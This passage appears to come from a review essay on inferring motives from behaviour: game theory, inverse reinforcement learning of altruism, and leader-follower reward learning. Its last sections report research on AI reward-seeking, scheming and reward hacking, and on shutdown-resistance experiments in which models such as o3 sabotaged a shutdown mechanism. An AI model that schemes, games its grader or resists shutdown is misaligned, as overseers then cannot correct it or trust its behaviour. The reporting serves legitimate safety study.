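As a remedy, Cummings and colleagues propose assuming that privacy penalties add up. Alice gets a fixed benefit from the blog she reads, and incurs a fixed penalty for each blog she reveals that she likes less. This assumption rules out some patterns of choice. Suppose that adding blog Y to a menu makes her switch from Z to X. The penalty for revealing that she prefers Z to Y must then be larger than the penalty for revealing that she prefers X to Y. If adding Y to other menus also makes her switch from W to Z and from X to W, additive penalties can't explain her choices, because each of the three penalties would have to be larger than the next, in a circle.

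Additivity makes the theory testable, but Alice's choices still don't reveal what she likes. If blog A were worth 1 point less to her, and revealing that she prefers any other blog to A were 1 point worse for her, every option on every menu containing A would be worth 1 point less, so her choices would stay the same. By repeating this change, we can move A from the top of her ranking to the bottom, just as a similar change turned Ruth's washing-up from a chore into a hobby. To learn Alice's ranking, the watcher needs other evidence, such as what she reads when she thinks nobody is watching. But people, like some AI systems, may notice when they are being watched.

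### Exaggerating to win a vote

Even people with nothing to hide may misrepresent what they want when a machine combines their preferences with other people's. If a robot sets the office temperature to the average of two people's requests, and your colleague has asked for 18 degrees, you can get the 20 you want by asking for 22.

In 1973 Allan Gibbard proved that this problem is hard to avoid. If a rule allows more than two outcomes and gives everyone a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do, then one person must be able to decide the outcome alone. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger and colleagues apply the theorem to a robot that learns from several people's demonstrations and then acts for all of them. The theorem applies when people care much more about what the robot will do than about the demonstrations. Choosing at random doesn't avoid the problem, because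 under a related theorem the only random rules that qualify are lotteries over rules that are nearly as restrictive.

They then looked for ways to manipulate a common IRL method. Two simulated people each gave one demonstration on a grid of 30 squares with three features, and the robot inferred a single reward function from both. The second person valued the first two features at 0.9 and 1 and did not value the third. When the first person valued only the first feature, the second did best by demonstrating honestly. When the first person valued only the third, the program found a better strategy for the second than honesty, which was to choose a demonstration that would pull the average of the two towards what she wanted, much like the request for 22 degrees.

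The experiment used one small environment, and the second person knew what the first had demonstrated. It shows that people can have a reason to mislead the robot, but it doesn't measure how often real people would find or use such a strategy.

### Are costly acts harder to fake?

It seems sensible to trust acts that require a sacrifice more than words, which usually don't. Fickinger and colleagues found some support for this in a second game, where people also receive the value of the options they demonstrate. Suppose a person's favourite option is worth 0.6 to her and the next best 0.4. She then loses at least 0.2 with each false demonstration. If the robot will act only once afterwards, she can't gain more than 0.6 by misleading it, so she has no reason to give more than three false demonstrations. If she gives 100 in all, at least 97 will be honest. But if the robot will act 100 times,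 she could gain up to 60, and 300 false demonstrations might be worthwhile.

How much an action reveals about motive therefore depends on how the effort of pretending compares with what the pretender stands to gain. Ben can apply this to Ada. Pushing the boulder was worth 2 to her before subtracting 1 for effort, whether she was kind or wanted the key. If the boulder were heavier and the effort subtracted 3, the push would have a net value of −1 under either motive, and she would push 27% of the time. She would push less often, but Ben would learn no more about her motive when she did.

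Ada's sacrifice helps Ben tell the two motives apart only if one is stronger than the other. Suppose the flower is worth 4 to Ben and pushing requires a sacrifice of 3 from Ada. If Ada is kind, pushing now has a net value of +1 to her, so she pushes 73% of the time. If she wants the key, the net value is still −1, so she pushes 27% of the time. But if the key were worth 10 to her, the net value would be 0.5 × 10 − 3 = +2, and she would push 88% of the time, more often than the kind Ada. A favour that requires a sacrifice is therefore good evidence of kindness only if Ben has some idea of how much he could be worth to a manipulator.

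Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, examine the same balance in a whole population. People with a visible taste for cooperation can do well because others cooperate with them, but this attracts mimics who only appear to have that taste. In the model, people can become more sophisticated at a cost, which gives them some chance of deceiving simpler people about what they will do. The *effective cost of deception* is the lowest ratio, across levels of sophistication, of the cost of that level to its chance of fooling the simplest opponents. Under fairly mild conditions, an outcome with the highest combined payoff can last only if a person would gain less than the effective cost of deception by secretly departing from it.

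With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, someone who defects against a cooperator gains 2 points. Suppose the only useful extra sophistication takes 0.5 points from an agent's payoff. If it works 20% of the time, the agent gives up an average of 2.5 points per success, which is more than the gain, and cooperation can survive. If it works half the time, the agent gives up an average of only 1 point per success, and the mimics win.

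Repetition raises the cost of pretending, but a patient manipulator may be willing to pay it. Suppose Ada does Ben a favour every day at a cost of 1 point, and gets what she wants the day after the last one. With discount factor γ, this pays only if the prize is worth more than the following amounts:

| Number of favours | Impatient Ada (γ = 0.9) | Patient Ada (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.7 | 10.6 |
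| 100 | about 376,000 | 173 |

If Ada is impatient, a hundred favours would rule out almost any scheme, but if she is patient, she might do them all to get a house. The cunning sender in the ultimatum game needed much less patience, because one fairly generous offer let him make low offers for up to eleven rounds.

If Ben knows that the key is worth 4 to Ada and that she can't want anything else from him, he might reason that a patient Ada would do at most three favours for it, so a fourth must be kindness. This reasoning holds only if she knew from the start how many favours it would take. If she thinks each morning that one more will be enough, she may carry on for weeks, because she can't undo the favours she has already done and weighs only the next one against the key.

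## Can an algorithm separate an agent's own reward from its concern for others?

Ben can judge Ada by what she does for other people as well as by how she treats him. If she moves boulders because she likes clear paths, who else uses the path shouldn't affect how often she pushes. If she does it out of kindness, she should push more often for people who gain more from a clear path.

Suppose Ada sometimes shares the path with Cara instead. Ada knows the flower is worth 2 to Ben and 1 to Cara, and β is 1. Let t be what a push is worth to Ada herself, minus the effort.

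| Ada's motive | t | λ | Pushes when with Ben | Pushes when with Cara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| Kindness | −1 | 1 | 73% | 50% |
| Spite | 3 | −1 | 73% | 88% |

An observer who sees Ada only with Ben has one equation, t + 2λ = 1, in two unknowns. Seeing her with Cara as well gives the observer the value of t + λ, which is enough to solve for both t and λ.

The observer in this example already knew what the flower was worth to Ben and Cara. Villin and Dimitrakakis ask whether she could work out everyone's intrinsic reward and altruism level at once, from behaviour alone. They prove that she can, under certain assumptions, if she sees each agent in two groups that are different enough.

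### What one group leaves open

In a group of n agents, the effective reward of agent i is

R_i(s, a) = r_i(s, a_i) + λ_i/(n − 1) · Σ r_k(s, a_k)

where s is the state, a is the list of everyone's actions, and the sum runs over the other members of the group. Dividing by n − 1 turns the sum into an average, so Ada doesn't care more about others in total just because there are more of them. It also means that three agents need a λ of 2, not 1, to have identical effective rewards and act as a team.

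Each agent's intrinsic reward depends only on the state and its own action. Ada's push therefore gives Ben no reward at the moment she makes it. It leads to a state where the path is clear, and Ben gets his reward when he picks the flower. Her concern for him affects her choice only through the long-run value of pushing. Villin and Dimitrakakis argue that this restriction loses no generality, because the state can record any interaction between the agents' actions.

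For Ada, Ben's habits are part of the environment, because they help determine what happens after she acts. An observer who sees only one group therefore faces the same ambiguity as in the example of Ruth's washing-up, where reward shaping turned a chore into a hobby. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that this ambiguity remains even if the observer knows every agent's altruism level.

Giving Ada a new partner is like moving her to a new environment, so the observer can use the test that Rolland and colleagues devised for single agents, with two groups in place of two environments. This *rank condition* requires that if the same change to Ada's own reward could hide a change to her long-run values in both groups, the change to her values must be a constant. The condition fails if Ben and Cara behave identically. It also fails if Ada can't affect what happens to her partner, because then her behaviour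 can't show any kindness.

If Ada is indifferent to others, two groups that pass this test determine her intrinsic reward up to a constant. If she isn't, her behaviour also depends on her partners' rewards, so the observer has to see each partner in two suitable groups too. This requires only one extra agent. In a two-player game, Ada, Ben and Cara can form three pairs, and each of them appears in two. Three groups are also enough in larger games.

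The main theorem covers the case where the observer doesn't know the agents' altruism levels, λ. If every agent satisfies the rank condition, she can determine each λ exactly and each intrinsic reward up to a constant. The same condition applies when she knows every λ, so according to the theorem, not knowing them adds no ambiguity.

### Three ways to cover up a mistake about altruism

Suppose Ada's λ is 1 but the observer thinks it is 0.5. The observer has left out half of Ada's concern for Ben, and has to change something else to explain Ada's behaviour. The proof shows that each of the three possible changes leads to a contradiction.

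She could change her estimates of Ada's long-run values, but the rank condition allows only a constant change across states. The missing concern varies from state to state because Ben gets more reward in some states than in others.

She could add the missing part to Ada's own reward, as if Ada enjoyed Ben's flowers herself. But she would have to add something different when Ada is with Cara, because Cara behaves differently and gets her rewards in different states. Ada has only one intrinsic reward function, and it can't contain both additions.

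The last possibility is to change the partners' rewards. If Ben enjoyed everything twice as much and Ada cared half as much about him, Ada would behave just the same. But Ben should then choose his favourite things more reliably, and his behaviour in two groups shows that he doesn't.

This last step depends on knowing β, since a careless chooser with strong preferences can look like a careful one with weak preferences. The theorem assumes that the observer knows β, that β is the same for every agent, and that the partners' rewards vary. If Ben got the same reward whatever happened, Ada's behaviour could not show whether she cared about it.

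The proof also seems to miss an exception. Suppose everyone has a λ of −1, and everyone gets 5 extra points when the sun shines. Each agent gains 5 from its own pleasure and loses 5 from resenting the others' pleasure, so nobody's effective reward changes, in any group. The observer can't detect the 5 points, even though they are not a constant. Villin and Dimitrakakis rule out such changes to one agent's reward by assuming that the other agents' rewards are already fixed up to a constant, but here all the rewards change together. The observer can still infer the altruism levels correctly, and the problem disappears if the levels differ even slightly from −1. However, a group where everyone has a λ of −1 is a zero-sum game, one of the standard cases that the model is meant to include.

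### Policies first, rewards second

The theorem assumes that the observer knows each agent's policy exactly. If she has only a limited record of behaviour, she needs a method that accounts for uncertainty. Villin and Dimitrakakis propose two such methods.

The direct method applies Bayes' rule to rewards. For each candidate set of intrinsic rewards and altruism levels, a program computes how agents with those motives would behave in a quantal response equilibrium, where everyone makes softmax choices given what the others do. It then calculates how probable the observed actions would be if agents behaved that way. Computing an equilibrium for every candidate is slow.

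The other method first uses the record to infer what each group's policies probably are, without modelling why anyone would follow them. It then searches for rewards that would make those policies nearly optimal. The probability of a candidate set of rewards is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by e^(−cΔ), where Δ measures how far the policies are from optimal under those rewards and c sets how strongly the method penalises that distance.

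The more successful version measures Δ with the *policy stability gap*. For each agent, the program takes the others' policies as given, calculates the agent's softmax response to them under the candidate rewards, and compares this response with what the agent actually does. It adds up the differences over all states, and Δ is the largest total for any agent.

Suppose there is one state and Ada pushes 73% of the time. If the candidate rewards predict 73%, her gap is 0. If they predict 50%, it is 0.11, and if they predict 27%, it is 0.46. With c = 10 and equal priors, the candidate that predicts 50% is a third as plausible as the one that fits exactly, and the one that predicts 27% is 1% as plausible. The program doesn't need to compute an equilibrium, because it only checks each agent's response to policies it has already inferred.

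Villin and Dimitrakakis slightly overstate their case when they say that this method doesn't require a model of how agents choose. It tolerates departures from softmax choice, but it still compares agents with that standard. An agent that tends to do whatever is worse for it would still look like an ordinary agent with the opposite rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that it is unclear whether departures from softmax choice capture how people are irrational.

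### Testing the methods on random games

The first experiment used randomly generated three-player games with 512 states and five actions. Four agents took part, making four different groups of three possible. Villin and Dimitrakakis gave each agent an intrinsic reward of 1 for some state-action pairs and 0 for the rest, and drew its λ at random from between −5 and 5. Every method received 200 records of 1,000 steps each, either all from one group or split equally among the four, so any advantage of using several groups could not be due to having more data.

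They also tested two existing methods, MAMQL and MAAIRL, which they adapted to use the formula with λ. They gave both methods the true value of β but data from only one group. The table shows the average squared error in the estimates of λ, scaled so that random guessing scores 1.

| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Policies first, with the stability gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Policies first, with a gap based on best responses | 0.392 | 1.431 |
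| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | not tested | 0.855 |
| MAAIRL | not tested | 3.313 |

With the stability gap, using four groups instead of one cut the error in λ about 15-fold and the error in the intrinsic rewards about sevenfold. MAAIRL did worse than guessing.

The direct method did surprisingly well with one group. In theory, one group leaves the rewards ambiguous, but the method also had a prior that favoured some of the candidates that fitted the data over others, and in these games the prior happened to work well. The method was less reliable in four-player games, where its results got worse with more data, probably because equilibria became harder to fit. It was also about 16 times slower on the three-player games, averaging 6,200 seconds compared with 384, according to the preprint by Villin and Dimitrakakis.

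The four-player games had six agents, who could form 15 groups of four. Using five of these groups reduced the ambiguity substantially. With more groups, each new partner added information, but there was less data for each group.

If a random guess means a number drawn evenly from between −5 and 5, an error of 0.024 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.6 in λ. That is accurate enough to distinguish an agent that strongly values others' welfare from one that strongly values their suffering, but not to detect the λ of roughly 0.11 that Stanley and colleagues' estimate implies for how people treat strangers.

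### A kinder partner in the kitchen

The second experiment simulated a kitchen based on the video game Overcooked, where players carry tomatoes to a pot, put the soup on a plate and deliver it. Three chefs worked in pairs. The first got a reward for delivering soup, the second for both cooking and delivering it, and the third for cooking it. They could help by passing each other ingredients or get in the way by blocking the pot. All three were mildly antisocial, with altruism levels drawn from the range −0.25 to 0.

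Villin and Dimitrakakis wanted to know whether a program could learn from these chefs how to be a good colleague. They gave each method 1,000 records, either from the first and second chefs only or split between all three pairs. They then replaced one of the first two chefs with an artificial partner, whose effective reward was

r̂₁ + λ_AI · r̂₂

when it stood in for the first chef. Here r̂₁ and r̂₂ are the intrinsic rewards that the method had inferred for the two chefs, and λ_AI is an altruism level that the researchers could set to anything from −8 to 8. The remaining chef pursued its own true reward and ignored its partner's. For comparison, the researchers also built a partner that knew both chefs' true rewards.

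The last column below shows how far the remaining chef's results differed, on average across all settings of λ_AI, from its results with this fully informed partner.

| Method | Error in λ | Error in intrinsic rewards | Error in the chef's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies first, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Policies first, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |
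| Copying the chefs' behaviour | – | – | 0.548 |

With data from all three pairs, the partner behaved almost exactly like the fully informed partner at every setting, although none of the data came from a kind chef. With MAMQL, increasing the partner's altruism didn't help the remaining chef and at some settings made that chef worse off.

This happens because λ_AI multiplies the method's estimate of what the chef wants, including any mistakes in it. At λ_AI = 0 the partner ignores the chef, so the mistakes do no harm, but at λ_AI = 8 it works hard to provide whatever it thinks the chef enjoys. For example, if a robot wrongly concluded that Ruth loves coffee, telling it to be kinder would lead it to make her more coffee.

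MAMQL used the same formula with λ as the other method but failed to separate its two parts, so its results don't show what happens when a method assumes that everyone is selfish. Most of MAMQL's disadvantage seems to come from having seen only one pair. When Villin and Dimitrakakis restricted their own method to one pair, its error in the chef's results rose from 0.025 to 0.330, most of the way to MAMQL's 0.450. They didn't test a method that fixed λ at zero, which might have done reasonably well because these chefs were close to indifferent.

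The experiment also gives more evidence about intrinsic rewards than about altruism. If a random guess again means a number between −5 and 5, an error of 0.008 corresponds to being wrong about λ by roughly 0.26, the full width of the range the chefs' levels came from. The method may therefore not have been able to identify the most antisocial chef. Building the new partner didn't require this, because the researchers chose λ_AI themselves and took only the intrinsic rewards from the method's inferences.

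### When agents don't fit the model

The agents in both experiments were programs that followed quantal response equilibria and shared a single β, so they were built to have exactly the kind of motives the methods allow for. Even so, in further tests with random games, Villin and Dimitrakakis found that inference became difficult when behaviour was almost random or almost perfect. When they made the prior over rewards nearly uniform, the estimates of intrinsic reward were no better than guessing. According to the theorem, unlimited data will settle the question, but with realistic amounts the answer depends partly on the prior.

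The model also assumes that agents know each other's intrinsic rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis point out that otherwise the agents' behaviour would change as they learned about each other. But Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) show in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* that agents can be considerate without this knowledge. Their simulated agents never see each other's rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward, then uses what it has learned to estimate how well the others are doing, as if it were in their place.

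Such agents played three games that tempt players to be selfish. In one, someone has to clean a river for no reward so that apples will grow for everybody. The agents learned to cooperate, and in two of the games the best of them did as well as agents that could see everyone's true rewards. In the main experiments all the agents valued the same things, so an agent was right to judge the others' values by its own.

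When tastes differ, an agent like this can mislead the observer badly. Suppose Ruth prefers tea by half a point and cares about Colin as much as herself (λ = 1), but assumes that he shares her tastes. Her effective reward then favours tea by 1 point, so she makes a pot for them both. Colin actually prefers coffee by a point and a half. An observer who assumes that Ruth knows this will solve 0.5 − 1.5λ = 1, get a λ of −1/3, and mistake Ruth's false belief about Colin's tastes for spite.

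A further assumption is that λ stays the same whoever the agent is with. Levine had to drop this assumption to explain how people bargain, and even infants seem to expect a helper to care more about some individuals than others. Suppose Ada is fond of Ben (λ = 1) and indifferent to Cara (λ = 0). Her own reward for pushing a boulder is t = −1, and a push is worth 2 to Ben and 1 to Cara. She pushes 73% of the time with Ben and 27% of the time with Cara. An observer who assumes a single λ has to solve t + 2λ = 1 and t + λ = −1, which gives λ = 2 and t = −3. The observer will conclude that Ada dislikes pushing three times as much as she really does, and that she cares twice as much about others as about herself.

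If λ can differ between partners, each new partner adds an unknown as well as evidence. Villin and Dimitrakakis say that the assumption of a constant λ across partners can be relaxed, but their proof depends on comparing the effect of the same λ in two groups.

### Is manipulation in the model?

Now suppose Ada doesn't care about Ben or Cara and wants the key to Ben's boathouse. She again pushes 73% of the time with Ben and 27% with Cara, who has no key. An observer who doesn't know about the key will again conclude that Ada has a λ of 2. The scheming Ada appears more generous than the kind Ada because the schemer treats the two partners more differently.

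Watching Ada with more partners could expose the mistake. Suppose a third neighbour has no key and the flower is worth 3 to him. An Ada with λ = 2 and t = −3 would push 95% of the time, but the scheming Ada would push only 27% of the time. No single λ fits all three partners, so the observer would at least know that her model was missing something.

The formula for effective reward has no term for manipulation, but the model can represent some of it in the long-run value of an action. Suppose the state records whether Ben has had a favour, and Ben tends to lend his key after one. Ada manipulates Ben's choices if her push leads to a state where he is more likely to lend her the key. The observer can see that the push has this effect, and so can explain it without assuming that Ada is altruistic.

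The theorem separates helping from harming, and both from a simple taste, but it doesn't deal with manipulating someone's beliefs. Every agent in the model sees the whole state and knows everyone's intrinsic rewards, so Ben has no false beliefs and Ada can't give him any. She can't win his trust by moving boulders, because he already knows what she wants. Nor can she try to harm him with a flower that she wrongly thinks will give him a rash.

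To include deception, a model would have to let Ben be unsure what Ada wants and change his mind after seeing her act. The simulations of fruit buyers and sellers work like this, but the seller in them knows exactly what kinds of buyer to expect.

### Does the theorem need a unique equilibrium?

A reward function can have more than one quantal response equilibrium, so the observer may not know which one she is seeing. With β = 5, for example, the two stag hunters could settle into hunting stag almost always or almost never. Villin and Dimitrakakis state that each reward function has only one equilibrium, citing a paper by Leonardos and colleagues about competition between agents, but a result about competitors need not hold for players who gain by coordinating.

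The theorem doesn't seem to depend on this claim. Villin and Dimitrakakis's proof in the preprint starts from the policies the observer has seen and uses only the fact that each one is a softmax response to the others, which is true in every equilibrium. But the hunters have to stay in the same equilibrium while she watches. If she pooled a season of stag hunting with a season of hare hunting, she would get an average policy that neither hunter ever followed.

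Uniqueness matters more for the methods. The direct method calculates how agents with given rewards would behave, and if there are several answers, it could pick the wrong one and reject the true rewards. The best-response version of the policies-first method also relies on uniqueness to justify one of its approximations. Even an observer who has recovered every reward correctly may be unable to predict how a new group will behave if the group could settle into either of two patterns.

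### Choosing moves that reveal more

Villin and Dimitrakakis point out that an observer can't always choose who works with whom. If she is one of the players, she can instead change her own behaviour and see how the other player responds. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study how to do this efficiently.

Bergerault and colleagues study a setting in which a *leader* commits to a policy and a *follower* responds with softmax choices. The leader knows her own reward but not the follower's. She doesn't need to recover his reward exactly, as long as she can use her estimate to find the policy that serves her best. Bergerault and colleagues measure failure by how much less reward the leader gets than she would if she knew his.

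They prove that sticking to one policy can make even this modest aim impossible. Suppose Ruth plays music on half of all evenings, at random, and Colin has to decide whether to stay in before he knows if tonight is one of them. Ruth would like him to stay. If Colin likes music, staying in is worth half a point more to him than going out when there is music and half a point less when there isn't. If he dislikes music, it is the other way round. With β = 1, he behaves as follows:

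| Ruth's policy | Colin stays in if he likes music | Colin stays in if he dislikes music |
|---|---|---|
| Music on half of evenings | 50% | 50% |
| Music every evening | 62% | 38% |
| No music | 38% | 62% |

As long as Ruth plays music half the time, the two possible Colins behave identically, so she would learn no more from a thousand evenings than from one. She needs to know which he is, because the best policy for one is the worst for the other. If she plays music every evening instead, she would typically be 95% sure after about 24 evenings.

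A different fixed frequency wouldn't avoid the problem. Bergerault and colleagues show that for any fixed policy there is a pair of followers who respond to it identically but call for opposite policies. However the leader uses that data, with at least one of the two followers she will fall short of her best result by more than a certain amount at least half the time. The same difficulty arose when Ben walked on 80% of mornings and the observer couldn't tell a kind Ada from a spiteful one. Unlike that observer, Ruth doesn't have to wait for someone else's habits to change.

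The algorithm that Bergerault and colleagues propose assumes that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of known features. For a poacher, these might be the number of animals in an area and the distance to it. The leader has to learn the weights. She gets a rough estimate during a warm-up period, using a mixture of policies worked out in advance. She then repeats three steps: she finds the weights that make the follower's past actions most probable, chooses the policy that should reveal the most about what she is still unsure of, and observes his response.

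Bergerault and colleagues prove that the leader's loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of responses she has seen after the warm-up. Halving the loss therefore takes about four times as many observations. They also construct a game where no algorithm can improve on this rate.

The guarantee requires a warm-up whose length grows exponentially with how reliably the follower picks his favourite option and how large his rewards can be. If the product of these two quantities rises from 1 to 3, the formula gives a warm-up about 160 times as long. A follower who almost always picks his favourite gives the leader little chance to see how he ranks the other options. Bergerault and colleagues say that in practice the algorithm can run with a shorter warm-up or none.

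They tested it on a simulated wildlife reserve, where a patrol tries to stop a poacher. Some of the rival methods also chose patrols, but at random, either once at the start or anew in each round. Others learned from examples of patrols and poachers already in equilibrium, a considerable advantage because producing such examples requires solving the game first. Over 50 runs, the algorithm did about as well as the best of these methods or better. They also checked whether a reward learned from 1,600 of the poacher's actions was still useful when the patrol's goals changed, for example to protect a different part of the reserve.

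The algorithm estimates the follower's effective reward and doesn't split it into his own tastes and his concern for others. A ranger may not care whether a poacher wants ivory or has a grudge against rangers, if both lead him to the same place. A leader who does care could add her own reward to the list of features, and its weight would be the follower's λ towards her. This would work only if no combination of the other features could reproduce her reward.

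The method also relies on the follower responding honestly to each policy, without thinking about what the leader will learn. A poacher who realised that the patrols were experiments could avoid his favourite area until the ranger had lost interest in it, much as the fruit buyer took the apple to get a cheaper orange.

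## Can the motives of AI systems be read from what they do?

A company that trains an AI system has much the same problem as the ranger. The company modifies the system based on the behaviour it sees, so a system that understood this could behave well just to influence those changes.

Most of the AI systems discussed here are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and then from reinforcement learning, in which a *grader* scores their work. A model that behaves well throughout its training may share its developers' aims. It may also be a *reward-seeker*, which does whatever it believes the grader rewards, or a *schemer*, which has some other aim and behaves well for now because misbehaviour would lead the developers to change it.

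All three explanations predict good behaviour in graded tasks, so seeing more of it can't help an observer choose between them, any more than further pushes could explain why Ada moved the boulder. They make different predictions only elsewhere:

| System | Graded task | The grader rewards what the user doesn't want | Nobody is checking and misbehaviour would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares its developers' aims | Behaves well | Serves the user | Behaves well |
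| Reward-seeker | Behaves well | Serves the grader | Hard to predict |
| Schemer | Behaves well | Probably serves the grader | Misbehaves |

This has already happened in a harmless form. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite the example of a program that learned a game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. The program had learned to run to the right rather than look for coins.

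Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* defines a motivation as a pattern that favours whatever actions it expects to lead to some result. On this definition, attributing a motive to a program is a way of predicting what it will do, and needn't imply that it has feelings or plans. *From personas to intentions* points out that two systems with different objectives can behave identically on almost every ordinary input, but their differences may matter a great deal in rare cases.

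Good behaviour in training doesn't show which explanation is right, so some researchers compare the explanations' prior probabilities. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and requires no extra reasoning. A schemer, by contrast, has to work out each time that pleasing the grader serves its real aim.

Bad behaviour can be just as ambiguous. Models often exploit flaws in how a grader scores them, which researchers call *reward hacking*. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that people often don't distinguish this behaviour from the motives that could explain it, such as seeking reward, wanting to look successful and scheming.

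### What can an observer do with a model?

Ben sees each of Ada's mornings only once, but an observer of a language model can start it from the same text a thousand times and count how often it does each thing. The observer can change one sentence and count again. The observer can also read the reasoning that many models write before they answer and, with enough access, examine the numbers they compute internally.

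Repeated runs are the most reliable of these. A thousand runs will usually estimate a rate to within about 3 percentage points, but only for the exact situation tested.

Editing the circumstances works as a test only if the model believes the edit. Højmark and colleagues think prompt-based tests of reward-seeking are bound to be unreliable, because models can be suspicious of what they read in the prompt.

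A model's written reasoning can reveal a lot about its motives. Højmark and colleagues describe a version of a model that was asked for a random odd number and also given what looked like stray data indicating that the grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. But models can also act on beliefs about the grader without writing them down, and their reasoning often doesn't match what they then do. Finding a motive in a model's reasoning is therefore stronger evidence than not finding one.

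Internal states could in principle reveal what a model leaves out, but so far the evidence is indirect. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor of internal activity found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Being aware of a grader doesn't show that the model was motivated by it, since a student can know that an exam counts and still care about the subject. Outsiders usually can't look inside the leading companies' models.

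### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, of OpenAI and Apollo Research, changed what a model believes without relying on the prompt. They trained it further on invented articles, papers and textbooks that treated a false claim as fact.

One such belief wouldn't be enough to show that the model is seeking reward. Suppose the documents imply that graders reward *list comprehensions*, a compact way of writing a loop in the programming language Python. If the model then writes more of them, it may be seeking reward. But it may also have concluded that users like them, or have read about them so often that it produces them more readily.

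The researchers therefore trained two copies of the model. One learned that the grader rewards comprehensions while the developer prefers ordinary loops, and the other learned the reverse. The *grader gap* is the percentage of comprehensions in the first copy's code minus the percentage in the second's. If the first copy used them 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developer's preference would have a negative gap. Both copies read about both styles, so familiarity with a style should not affect the gap.

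They applied this to versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, such as the user and the developer, the gap stayed small.

The same method worked for honesty. In one test, a model had to promise not to use a tool it needed for its task. Whether the late version of o3 kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty or finishing the task. This belief had much less effect on the early version's behaviour.

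The researchers tested the measure on models whose dispositions they already knew. The gap was 86 points in a model that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. The researchers also trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified which of these each model had been trained to please.

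This is good evidence that training made o3 more responsive to graders, though it doesn't show how the finished product behaves. It also can't distinguish a system that values approval for its own sake from a schemer that uses approval to protect some other aim. Both would side with the grader, and Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking.

### Why did some models resist being shut down?

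In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, set language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. When Palisade added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still sometimes sabotaged the mechanism, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

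A model might do this to survive or to finish the maths. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tried to separate the two by running a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several conditions:

| Condition | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to comply with a shutdown message | 84% |
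| Also told that this takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| Also told that it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

Gemini complied immediately in 7% of runs. The researchers counted anything else as a failure, including saving its work or looking at a file first, so the other 93% were not necessarily sabotage. Palisade, by contrast, counted only successful sabotage.

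Gemini never resisted in the last condition, where it had no unfinished task to protect but a wish to survive would still have given it a reason to resist. The clarified instructions also ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini, in about 500 runs each. When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction, its reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. The researchers concluded that the models had received conflicting instructions and that it was unclear which took priority.

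The threat to wipe the model is weaker evidence than it looks. In a third of the failures under the original instructions, and 89% of those under the version with an advance instruction, Gemini's reasoning mentioned that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. A model that doesn't believe it is about to be wiped has no reason to resist, even if it wants to survive. A clear order could also outweigh a wish to survive without removing it, and the researchers accept that a mild preference for survival is possible. Finally, 1,000 runs without a failure don't prove that the failure rate is zero, since a true rate of up to about 0.3% could produce the same result.

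Palisade had meanwhile tried its own clearer instructions, with less success. It told models to allow the shutdown even if they hadn't finished, and to put this above "literally any other instruction". Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that resistance mostly fell but didn't disappear. In xAI's Grok 4 it rose from 93% to 97%. Palisade's researchers considered unclear instructions and survival behaviour as explanations, but said these "can't be the whole explanation".

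Google DeepMind then tried Palisade's wording in its own test and confirmed that it worked less well than Google DeepMind's wording. This supports the view that small differences in wording matter a great deal. It doesn't explain Grok 4, which Google DeepMind didn't test. Grok 4's resistance should have fallen if unclear instructions were the cause.

Palisade later published the work as *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials and thirteen models. Models were less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Neither explanation predicts this. A wish to survive shouldn't depend on where an instruction appears, and one might expect a model merely unsure of its priorities to give the system prompt more weight.

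Both groups now attribute most of the resistance to shutdown to the unfinished task, but they leave open how far that motive extends. In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, one reader argued that theorists had predicted this danger, because an AI system can achieve almost any goal better if nobody turns it off. An explicit order can prevent one kind of resistance, but developers can't anticipate every harmful act that would help with a task. One of the researchers replied that the experiment gives evidence only of resistance to a particular shutdown to finish a particular task, not of a general tendency towards self-preservation.

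The reply seems right about the experiment, but the objection is mainly about what more capable systems will do. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) warns against drawing conclusions about such systems too quickly from the experiment. It accepts that some models resist in some situations, but suggests that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Showing that future systems would resist when their actions threatened a catastrophe requires a further argument.

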